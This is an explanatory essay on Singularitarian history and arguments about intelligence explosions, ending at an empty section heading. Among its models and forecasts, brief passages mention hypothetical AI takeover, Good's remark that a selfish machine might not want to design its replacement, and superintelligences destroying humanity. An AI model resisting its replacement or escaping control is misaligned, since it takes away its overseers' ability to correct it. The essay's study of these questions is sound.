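# Singularitarian views on AI and the rhetoric of certainty in debates about machine intelligence

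## Who are the Singularitarians, and what do they believe?

Singularitarians think that machines will probably become more intelligent than humans, and they work to bring this about or to make it go well. They predict that change will then become too fast or too strange to foresee, and they call this point the Singularity. Technology enthusiasts began calling themselves Singularitarians in the 1990s. Today critics use the name more than believers do, and they apply it loosely, sometimes to anyone who takes the prospect seriously.

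Critics have long complained that Singularitarians sound more certain than the evidence allows. Defenders reply that the sceptics were even more certain and often turned out to be wrong. The dispute is hard to judge without knowing which claim is at issue, because people have used "the Singularity" for several different predictions.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. Recursive self-improvement means AI building better AI, which is then even better at building AI. If this process speeds up, the result is an intelligence explosion.

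The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it marks a point at which a quantity stops being well defined, often because it becomes infinite. In *Singularitarian FAQ*, an early introduction for newcomers, Worley took the metaphor almost literally, imagining an AI that designs a processor twice as fast as its own, moves onto it, and then needs only half as long to design the next one. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to 2, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. The arithmetic is correct, but the scenario requires design time to shrink in exact proportion to processor speed, with no waiting for factories or experiments, and no physical device can keep doubling in speed forever. In ordinary use, the word means only progress too fast for people to follow.

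### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest use of "singularity" that Singularitarians cite comes from an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation about ever faster technical progress, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The sentence is Ulam's summary of the conversation, though later writers often attribute it to von Neumann. Ulam did not record who chose the word "singularity", and he did not mention thinking machines in the summary.

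The British statistician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a machine good enough to design a better machine would set off an "explosion", which might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Some collections of quotations leave that condition out. Good also thought that human survival depended on building the machine early, so he was both in a hurry to get it and worried about controlling it.

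Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized "the Singularity" as the name for this prospect. He recalled first using the term on a panel in 1982, and it appeared in print in his short piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. The entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces both the recollection and the piece. He compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole and complained that it made realistic stories about the far future impossible to write.

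Ten years later, Vinge set out the argument at a symposium sponsored by NASA. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large computer networks that do the same, links between people and computers close enough to make the users superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building pure AI. He also distinguished his view from that of von Neumann, whom he took to be describing normal progress. Vinge considered smarter-than-human intelligence the essence of the Singularity, and thought that without it people would merely get "a glut of technical riches".

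Vinge was more confident about some parts of his prediction than others. He expected the Singularity within about thirty years but allowed that it might never come. He reported a minority view that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, in which case the computers of 1992 might fall short of a brain by a factor of ten billion. Yet he had no doubt that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first. His certainty depended on the Singularity being possible, so readers who remember only "it will" will think he was surer than he was.

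Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, brought the idea of the Singularity to a mass audience with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005 and returned to it in *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024. He bases his argument on the long exponential growth of computing power, and he thinks critics go wrong because they assume that technological change is linear. He defines a Singularitarian as anyone who has understood the idea and thought through what it means for their own life. This definition does not require any action, unlike the one the movement had adopted in 2000.

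### The Singularitarian Principles

Mark Plus coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in the concept of a Singularity. Plus belonged to the Extropians, a group with strongly libertarian leanings made up of transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind). The word caught on among them. When More (2001) compiled a list of Extropian coinages, "singularitarian" was among the obvious ones still to be added.

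Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist aged 20, gave the term "Singularitarian" a stricter meaning in *The Singularitarian Principles*, a kind of charter he published on 1 January 2000 and revised the following year. Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that a Singularitarian is "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity", so thinking a Singularity possible or probable was no longer enough. He attached rough numbers to the requirement, counting help when the occasion arises as 25 per cent, looking for occasions as 50, and planning and creating them as 80.

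This principle, Activism, is one of four that Yudkowsky treated as part of the definition. Another, called "Singularity", leaves open what the event will be like. One Singularitarian might expect rapid economic growth that ends poverty, and another might expect the planet to be converted into tiny computers. Yudkowsky thought that both should do much the same work in the meantime. A third principle, Globalism, requires a Singularitarian to share the fate of everybody else. It excludes someone who hopes to be the first to copy her mind into a computer and leave the rest of humanity behind, even though she may be trying to cause a Singularity. It doesn't exclude someone who expects the machines to exterminate humanity, as long as she expects to die too.

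The principle of Ultratechnology matters most to later disputes. It defines the Singularity as a "natural, non-mystical, technologically triggered event". Yudkowsky's test was that something done by pressing a button is technology, while something done by chanting a spell is magic. The Singularity would happen because people caused it, not because morality or destiny required it. Religious believers could take part if they kept their beliefs out of the engineering and preferably mentioned them no more than once. Anyone whose real aim was Armageddon, he wrote, should call himself an Armageddonist. He said openly that he wanted to stop cranks from taking over the idea once it became public. The principle governs how Singularitarians talk and what they build, but it cannot settle whether the belief affects people as a religion does. In the same document, Yudkowsky also offers the hope of an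 "Apotheosis", with endless growth and eternal life for every human being.

Yudkowsky offered five further principles, including Apotheosis, to describe what Singularitarians tend to think, and he allowed for exceptions. He hedged Apotheosis: "It's not a promise. It can never be a promise." Superintelligences might have no reason to like people and might break them up for their atoms. Under the principle of Independence, no one, including Yudkowsky, has authority over other Singularitarians. Under the principle of Intelligence, members should value clear thinking above any ideology, including Singularitarianism.

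The remaining two are about strategy. Under Solidarity, Yudkowsky argued that humanity's best chance of survival was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. He reasoned that somebody would eventually create either a superweapon, probably using nanotechnology (molecular-scale machinery), or a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. Nonsuppression rules out trying to ban or regulate any technology, even one believed to be deadly. Yudkowsky wrote that bans would leave the technology to rogue states and terrorists, and that fear of one invention would spread to the rest.

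The early documents differ in how certain they sound. Yudkowsky disclaimed any promise, but Worley told newcomers that Singularitarians regard the Singularity as inevitable. In another answer, Worley conceded that a catastrophe might prevent it for a very long time or for good. A newcomer who read only the answer calling it inevitable would have missed this qualification.

### From hastening the Singularity to trying to stop it

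Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. This goal rested on a moral assumption. Yudkowsky recalled having once been sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical". If that were true, the safest course would be to build the machine quickly and let it work out what was right.

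Yudkowsky gave up the assumption within about three years. He came to think that a machine could be extremely capable and still pursue goals that have nothing to do with human welfare, so somebody would have to work out how to give it good goals. The institute turned most of its research to this problem, which the field now calls alignment. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* traces the shift through the mission statements on the institute's tax forms. Until 2006 the mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2010 the institute added the aim of improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology, and in 2013 it adopted the more guarded goal of ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact.

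The institute also changed its name. From 2006 to 2012 it ran an annual Singularity Summit, which it launched with Kurzweil. In December 2012 it sold the conference to Singularity University, a school Kurzweil had helped start, which taught new technologies to entrepreneurs and others. The following month the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and MIRI (2013) explained that it wanted to avoid confusion between the two organisations. Joshua Fox, who followed both, wrote in *The Singularity Wars* that they had "almost nothing to do with each other except for the word".

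MIRI now describes human extinction as the default outcome of building smarter-than-human AI, and holds that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether until researchers have solved the alignment problem. In 2025 its staff drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This position is far from that of the Principles, where Yudkowsky likened suppressing technologies to steering a car by shooting out its tyres.

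The reversal was narrower than it looks. Yudkowsky changed his mind about the default outcome of superintelligence and, much later, about bans, but not about whether superintelligence can exist or how much it matters. The history is evidence that the group is willing to follow an argument against its own founding purpose. It also means that the founder's early confidence was misplaced on a point where he now thinks human survival is at stake.

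### Three schools that share a word

By 2007 the word "Singularity" covered at least three theories. In a post published that year by MIRI (2007), which then had a different name, Yudkowsky sorted them into schools and gave each a core claim and a bolder "strong" claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much is coming | Change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can date new technologies, AI included, fairly precisely | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
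| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind, and not just richer in gadgets | Predicting a smarter mind takes an equally smart one, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than ours can design minds that are smarter again, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process races to superintelligence before it meets physical limits | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

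The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. Anyone who holds the strong event-horizon view must object that the forecaster can't predict what a smarter mind will do. Anyone who holds the strong explosion view must object too, because once machines do the research, progress runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and outpaces Moore's law. The two objectors also disagree with each other, since someone who thinks the future is absolutely unpredictable can't consistently predict a rapid climb to superintelligence.

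Outsiders regularly confuse Yudkowsky's and the institute's views with Kurzweil's. A contributor to *Suggest alternate names for the Singularity*, an online discussion held when the institute was looking for a new name, described an AI researcher who saw the word "Singularity" and replied with a critique of Kurzweil's curves, apparently without reading the institute's summary of its own position. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan admits that he went into a 2008 conversation believing Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. In the later interview, Yudkowsky rejected most of Kurzweil's picture, so a critique of Kurzweil's curves does not address Yudkowsky's argument. He told Horgan that AI is a software problem, so Moore's law cannot predict when it will arrive. He thought the first superhuman minds were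 unlikely to come from merging humans with machines. He also thought the world had changed more between 1930 and 1970 than between 1970 and 2010, which is close to the opposite of accelerating change.

### Five claims

Each school still bundles several predictions together. Arguments about the Singularity become easier to follow if one takes the bundle apart into five claims:

1. Superintelligence is possible: people, or machines that people build, can create it.
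2. It is near: it will arrive within decades at most.
3. It will come fast: the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence will be too short for society to adjust along the way.
4. It will be very good or very bad for humanity, with little chance of anything in between.
5. People must act now to influence the result.

If the Singularity is near, it must be possible, but the claims are otherwise only loosely linked. Yudkowsky, the best-known Singularitarian, asserted that it was possible but declined to say that it was near. He told Horgan that the only threshold he cared about was the one at which AI software becomes capable of strong self-improvement, and that nobody had a graph of progress towards it, so it could not be known to be near or far. (MIRI's leaders have since grown more worried about an early arrival.) Vinge never treated even possibility as settled. His own list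 of his writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, includes a 2007 talk titled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

How fast the Singularity would happen is a separate question. *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge's (2005) conference outline, contrasts "soft" and "hard" takeoffs. A takeoff is the passage from ordinary technology to what lies beyond the Singularity, and a soft one might be slow enough for people to adapt to. In the interview with Horgan, Yudkowsky likewise described a world in which an AI starts to improve itself, finds less to improve with each round, and stalls. He did not expect that to happen, but he presented it as a factual question that nobody could settle by definition.

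A superintelligence also need not be a catastrophe or a paradise. Yudkowsky told Horgan that his institute's worrying would prove unnecessary under some conditions. The methods engineers develop to control weak AI might also work on strong AI, or sufficiently advanced minds might naturally turn out to be kind, as he had believed before 2000. In either case, a person could accept that superintelligence is possible, near and fast without seeing an emergency.

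The call to act depends least on the other beliefs. A modest chance of a very large loss can justify preparation, as it does when people insure a house, so people can support acting now without being confident that superintelligence is near. The call also doesn't specify what people should do. In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted them to build AI faster, whereas MIRI now wants them to stop. Vinge thought the Singularity could not be prevented but hoped that people could still influence its starting conditions, though he admitted that the right way to do so might not be clear.

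A combination of claims can never be more probable than its least probable member, a rule that Yudkowsky pressed on Horgan when asked about becoming a "superintelligent cyborg". Someone who gives the first of the five claims 80 per cent, and each later claim 80 per cent if the earlier ones are true, should give all five together 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. A believer who is fairly confident at every step should therefore still expect at least one claim to be false. But a sceptic with good reason to doubt the combination may have no good reason to doubt that superintelligence is possible, or even that it is near.

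### Who holds these views in 2026

Several overlapping groups now hold some or all of the five claims. The rationalists are a community devoted to better reasoning that formed around LessWrong, the website Yudkowsky started in 2009, and the Singularity Institute recruited from it. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, and many of them rank AI among the gravest dangers to humanity. According to Timelines, their main conference, EA Global, adopted some features of the old Singularity Summit and for some years had the same organiser, Amy Willey Labenz. Forecasters who publish probabilities for the arrival of AGI are a third group, though a forecaster can predict a date without having an opinion about what anyone should do.

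The most influential people who hold these views run or work at the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Several company heads say openly that their own firms may create superintelligence, and some also warn that it could be disastrous. They disagree with MIRI mostly about the fifth claim. Both sides want action, but the companies conclude that careful people should build the technology, while MIRI concludes that nobody should.

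Few people in any of these groups call themselves Singularitarians, and many reject the name. Yudkowsky told Horgan that he had stopped using "Singularity" because it had become a suitcase word with incompatible meanings. *Singularitarianism*, by steven0461, Trenor and Sotala, records that as others began to apply "Singularitarian" to anyone who merely predicts a Singularity, he suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists rename themselves the "Elder Singularitarians". Even enthusiasts for Kurzweil's ideas may decline the label. In *4 Reasons I Don't Identify as a Singularitarian*, Cannon (2016) writes that people who hear a transhumanist speak warmly of Moore's law tend to assume, wrongly in Cannon's case, that the speaker is a Singularitarian.

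## Why would machine intelligence improve itself explosively?

I. J. Good made the argument in a few lines of a 1965 paper. An ultraintelligent machine, as he defined it, would be better than people at designing machines too. So if people designed the first one, it could design one better than itself. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

The first steps of Good's argument follow from his definition, but his claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" result does not. Each improvement might be smaller than the last, so that the series of machines levels off, perhaps not far above where it began. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote Good's sentence and answer that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input holds back self-improvement.

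In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good imagined that engineers would begin with a machine that had only a small lizard's potential, then spend many times as much to match a baby's. Spending slightly more would produce a baby Newton. People would teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Good noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its replacement, but that people could get round this by letting it improve itself. He also accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that there was none. He guessed the date would be 1978.

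### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument so that anyone who rejects it has to name the step that fails. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

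1. AI will arrive before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

It follows that AI++ will arrive as well. Chalmers adds the proviso "absent defeaters" to each premise and to the conclusion. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" within decades, which is slower than most Singularitarians expect. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems: a disaster, a lack of interest, or somebody preventing it. Chalmers kept the definition that narrow on purpose. If a defeater were anything at all that prevents superintelligence, the conclusion would be trivial. (The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard the argument as a talk and complained in a piece for IEET, a technology think-tank, that Chalmers refused to define the three terms. The published paper defines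 them.)

The first premise depends on people being able to reproduce human intelligence artificially. Chalmers gives two reasons to think they can. First, the brain appears to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to simulate any machine closely enough to copy its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. A critic could reply that non-physical processes help to run the brain, or that evolution needed extraordinary luck. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so it is no objection that a machine would lack consciousness or real understanding.

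The second premise requires an "extendible" method, meaning one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers points out that it isn't extendible, because parents can't get more intelligent children by doing it better. Copying a brain into a computer isn't obviously extendible either, since beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Someone who accepts the first premise and rejects the second has to believe that human intelligence happens to be at or near the limit of what engineers can build.

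Good's inference depends on the third premise, which in turn depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can make a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, fifty generations multiply intelligence by more than a hundred. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, the total gain never gets much above 20 per cent. The thesis only has to hold for as many steps as it takes to reach superintelligence.

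Chalmers supports the thesis with little more than a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. Turing was only somewhat better at design, he argues, but could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing important. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) argues that this is far too little evidence. The example comes from the start of computing, before people had made the easy discoveries, and high returns at one moment are no evidence that returns stay high. It also conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Thorstad is right about the example. Chalmers himself called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, though he thought that if anything prevented one, it would most likely be a choice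 by people or the machines not to continue.

### A model of the feedback loop

Economists have since replaced "intelligence" in this argument with something they can try to measure. Let A stand for the quality of AI software, for example how much work an AI system gets out of a given number of chips. Research improves A, and two numbers govern how much:

- λ (lambda) measures the returns to research effort. If λ is 1, twice the effort brings twice the rate of progress. Below 1, extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work.
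- β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of A divides the progress from a given effort by 2^β.

The growth rate of software efficiency, A, is proportional to E^λ × A^(−β), where E is research effort. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling software efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so E rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). As software improves, its growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Economists write this comparison as a ratio, r = λ/β, with the threshold at r = 1. The ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort.

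Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of A takes 12 months. At r = 2, β is 0.5, so each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.5, or 1.41, and the next doubling takes 0.71 times as long. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better:

| r | β | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.71 times | 16 days | just under 40 months |
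| 1 | 1 | the same | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 times | 512 years | 1,023 years |

At r = 2 the doubling times form the series 12 + 8.5 + 6 + 4.2 + …, whose total never exceeds about 41 months. In the model, the software therefore goes through infinitely many doublings, and becomes infinitely good, by about month 41. At r = 0.5 the software keeps improving by the same amount every year, but that amount is a shrinking fraction of its existing quality.

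The equation no longer describes anything real when it reaches infinity. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, explains why. Researchers have to solve some problems in sequence, chips can only run so fast, and r must fall below 1 as software approaches the best that physics and mathematics allow. A training run also takes time. In the example above, the fifth doubling takes 3 months, which is about how long companies now need to train a leading model. From then on, training time limits the pace, unless somebody finds a way to shorten the training run or do without it.

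Self-improvement could go a long way even if it eventually reaches a limit. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates, with large uncertainty, that software could become about a trillion times more efficient before it reaches its limits. It puts the theoretical maximum rate of progress at about a hundred times the recent rate, which would double the effective computing power behind AI training every day or so.

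### What is r?

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a central estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It thinks the odds are about even that software progress would accelerate once AI did all the research.

The best data come from chess. Developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, record how many tests they run and how much each change strengthens the program. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* treats the tests as research effort, converts the gains in playing strength into equivalent computing time, and estimates r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold of 1 is just over one standard error above that estimate, so the chess data are weak evidence against an explosion. Epoch AI's median estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving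 software all exceed 1, but each rests on a single measured growth rate, and Epoch AI gives them less weight than the chess result. The paper concludes that the data are not strong evidence for an explosion driven by software alone.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues report central values between 1.2 and 1.9, and two of the three 90 per cent intervals include values below 1. Averaging the estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start from the current rate, at which software improvements double training efficiency about every four and a half months, and find that progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half. This assumes that AI does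 all the research, that r stays constant and that nothing else slows progress.

These estimates may attribute to software some gains that came from hardware, because computing power grew enormously over the years they cover and some software improvements work only at large scale. That would make r too high, and more data of the same kind won't fix it. Most estimates also leave out improvements that engineers make after the main training run, which pushes r too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of people publishing in a field, which could be wrong in either direction.

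Precise formulas can hide how rough their inputs are. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates the feedback loop, starting from an estimate of how much research speeds up when AI first takes it over. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader objected to a forecast in which half the inputs to one estimate came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess. The reader worried that people would mistake formality for evidence. That worry applies to any single figure for r. The range is more informative, and it runs from a process that fizzles out to an explosion within a few years.

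### Three loops instead of one

The model above holds the number of chips fixed. But AI could also design better chips, and robots could build the factories that make them. Forethought distinguishes three types of intelligence explosion by how many of these loops it takes to make progress accelerate:

| Type | What AI has to automate | Slowest step in the loop | Odds that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective computing power |
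| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | AI research | Training a new model (months) | about 50% | about 10¹² times |
| AI-technology | AI research and chip design | Bringing new chips into production (many months) | about 75% | about 10¹⁸ times |
| Full-stack | All of that, plus building and running the factories | Building a chip factory (years) | about 90% | about 10²³ times |

The odds are Forethought's rough judgements, and they leave aside regulation and war. Even so, a sceptic who shows that software alone can't sustain an explosion has ruled out only the most sudden type. The other types are likelier and would be slower, because people build chip factories over years and in the open. Forethought thinks it plausible that a full-stack explosion would begin at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, which weakens the claim that society would have no time to adjust, at least in the early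 stages. A slower explosion would also spread power more widely. Forethought expects a software explosion to favour whoever owns the chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States, whereas a full-stack one would involve countries with a strong industrial base.

Once the loop includes factories and robots, the question concerns the whole economy, and economists disagree about that too. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued that explosive growth is "hard to avoid" even on conservative assumptions, because new knowledge offsets the falling returns to adding machines and workers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* replies that their conclusion requires "a few mammoth assumptions", starting with how fully new knowledge offsets those falling returns.

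### Do ideas run out too fast?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell. In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in computer chips. Between 1971 and 2014, the semiconductor industry kept Moore's law going only by putting in ever more labour and capital, while the productivity of its research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad adds that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so handing the work to machines doesn't remove it.

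The growth model already accounts for this objection through β. Progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, provided the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. If research productivity under Moore's law fell eighteenfold while chips kept improving at the same rate, then research effort must have risen about eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. In the same 43 years, at one doubling every two years, the chips doubled about 21 times. That is roughly five doublings of output for each doubling of effort, the same figure Forethought reports for hardware. Moore's law, the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, therefore has an r of about 5, far above the threshold. Chip progress never became explosive because better chips didn't supply the extra researchers, who had to come from the human population and its budgets.

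The figure somewhat overstates the case for an explosion, because it counts money spent on equipment as well as researchers, and the return to thinking alone would be lower. Chips are also only one field. Bloom and colleagues put r at about 0.32 for the American economy as a whole, and at that level automated research would slow down from the start. Still, evidence of falling research productivity can't settle the matter on its own. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes from the available estimates that the feedback could outweigh diminishing returns.

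Thorstad's better argument is that r need not stay at its current value. Sceptics can grant that returns are high today. They doubt that returns will stay high while AI improves by many powers of ten, and nobody can show that they will by extending a recent trend. Thorstad recalls a well-known model from 1960 that fitted past world population growth well with the same kind of runaway curve, which reached an infinite population in 2026. Population growth slowed soon afterwards, and the world in 2026 has a little over eight billion people.

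Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the quantities engineers improve. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. Chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This argument depends heavily on the choice of scale, however. Chess ratings are logarithmic by design, with every 400 points multiplying a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. Chalmers had noticed the same difficulty with his own argument for an intelligence explosion, which can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a rescaled version of it. Measuring A in computing power avoids this problem, but the model then has to assume that twice the efficiency is worth twice the researchers. Chan and colleagues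 call this assumption questionable when the gain is in ability rather than number. They also point out that it could underestimate the gain, since perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can match one genius.

### Experiments and other slow steps

AI researchers have to test their ideas as well as think of them, and testing takes chips. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI in 2024 used about a tenth of its research computing power for the final training runs of its products and most of the rest for experiments. A million automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

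Extra researchers can keep speeding up AI progress if better thinking lets them learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments, but they soon stop helping if every idea needs its own large test. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate which is true from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power, but the answer depends on what counts as a useful experiment. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, a software explosion looks impossible. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help. They would reduce the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size, but the largest training runs, and therefore the experiments, would grow by the same factor.

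Defenders reply that researchers already predict the behaviour of large models from very small ones, and that automated researchers could get better at this or move to methods that need fewer tests. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed and know of no data that shows whether useful experiments have to get larger.

A related limit holds for any process with several parts. If AI speeds up the steps that take nine-tenths of the time but not the rest, the whole process can run at most ten times faster, however good the AI becomes. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts. AI quickly improves the parts of its own design that are easy to test, such as the code that runs on each chip, and progress then slows to the speed of the parts that are hard to test, such as the basic architecture. Some of the easy parts also have little room for improvement. Code that already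 uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can only double in efficiency. People living through such a spurt could mistake it for the beginning of an explosion.

### One intelligence or many skills

Good and Chalmers write as if intelligence were one quantity that a machine can have more of. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, rejected this view in a 2017 essay. He argued that minds differ in many separate skills and that no single scale ranks them all. A squirrel remembers the locations of thousands of nuts, which no person could do, yet nobody concludes that the squirrel is more intelligent. If he is right, "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, and a machine couldn't improve itself along a single scale of intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker has made a similar objection.

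The AI researcher François Chollet went further in the same year, arguing that a mind works only together with a body, a culture and a set of problems. In his view, most of what makes people capable lies outside their heads, in language, books and tools, so a better brain in the same surroundings would not achieve much. Chollet also pointed to science as a system that already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods. By his account, it has advanced at a roughly steady pace while the number of scientists grew exponentially. He later proposed defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, given what it already knows.

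Chalmers had already answered Kelly's objection. He argued that an explosion requires only one skill that can improve itself, not general intelligence. Programming is an example, because better programmers can write programs that are better still at programming. Other abilities will explode too if they improve along with that skill, so Kelly's point bears on how many do. Some may not. Chalmers thought such a skill was more plausibly linked to doing science than to being happy. Cunningham and colleagues use the same idea in their model, which separates the "narrow" abilities that improve AI from the "broad" ones that matter to the economy. They show that the narrow abilities could accelerate while the broad ones don't, producing a machine that is superhuman at AI research, and perhaps at mathematics and coding, but ordinary at much else.

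Chollet's comparison with science is harder to answer because it is a claim about r for research as a whole. One can reply, as with Moore's law, that science doesn't create its own scientists. But this is only a partial answer, because scientists also had to wait for telescopes, clinical trials and particle accelerators, and having more scientists would not have made those waits much shorter.

### S-curves and exponentials

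Ray Kurzweil bases his prediction of the Singularity on a different argument, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that an evolving process uses the products of each stage to make the next, so it speeds up exponentially. He applies this to life, to technology and above all to computing, and calculated in 2001 that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. The law is a claim about history that Kurzweil extends into the future, and it doesn't depend on machines that redesign themselves.

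Theodore Modis, a physicist who turned to forecasting, objects that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. Rabbits on an island, sales of a new product and the spread of a disease all follow an S-curve, in which growth speeds up and then slows as the total approaches a ceiling. The start of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. A quantity that has reached 1 per cent of its ceiling still grows at 99 per cent of the rate it would have with no ceiling, so the early data hardly show that a ceiling exists, let alone where it is.

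Kurzweil accepts that growth in any single technology levels off, but argues that a new technology takes over whenever an old one runs out. Computing moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and although each followed its own S-curve, growth across the series stayed exponential. Modis replies that a series of S-curves also has a ceiling. In 2002 he fitted an exponential and an S-curve to a list of milestones running from the Big Bang to modern technology, and found that an S-curve with change already near its fastest fit them too. Such lists are poor evidence for either side, because the people who compile them remember more of the recent past, and so the milestones cluster near the present whatever the actual pace of change.

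Modis is right that machine intelligence can't grow infinitely, since every physical process has a ceiling, but his argument doesn't establish how high that ceiling is. The Singularitarians would be wrong if the S-curve flattened when AI was a little better than people, but right about nearly everything except infinite growth if it flattened a trillion times higher. Kurzweil's cascade argument is no more secure, because it requires a successor each time a curve flattens, and five past successors don't guarantee a sixth.

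### Could one project race ahead?

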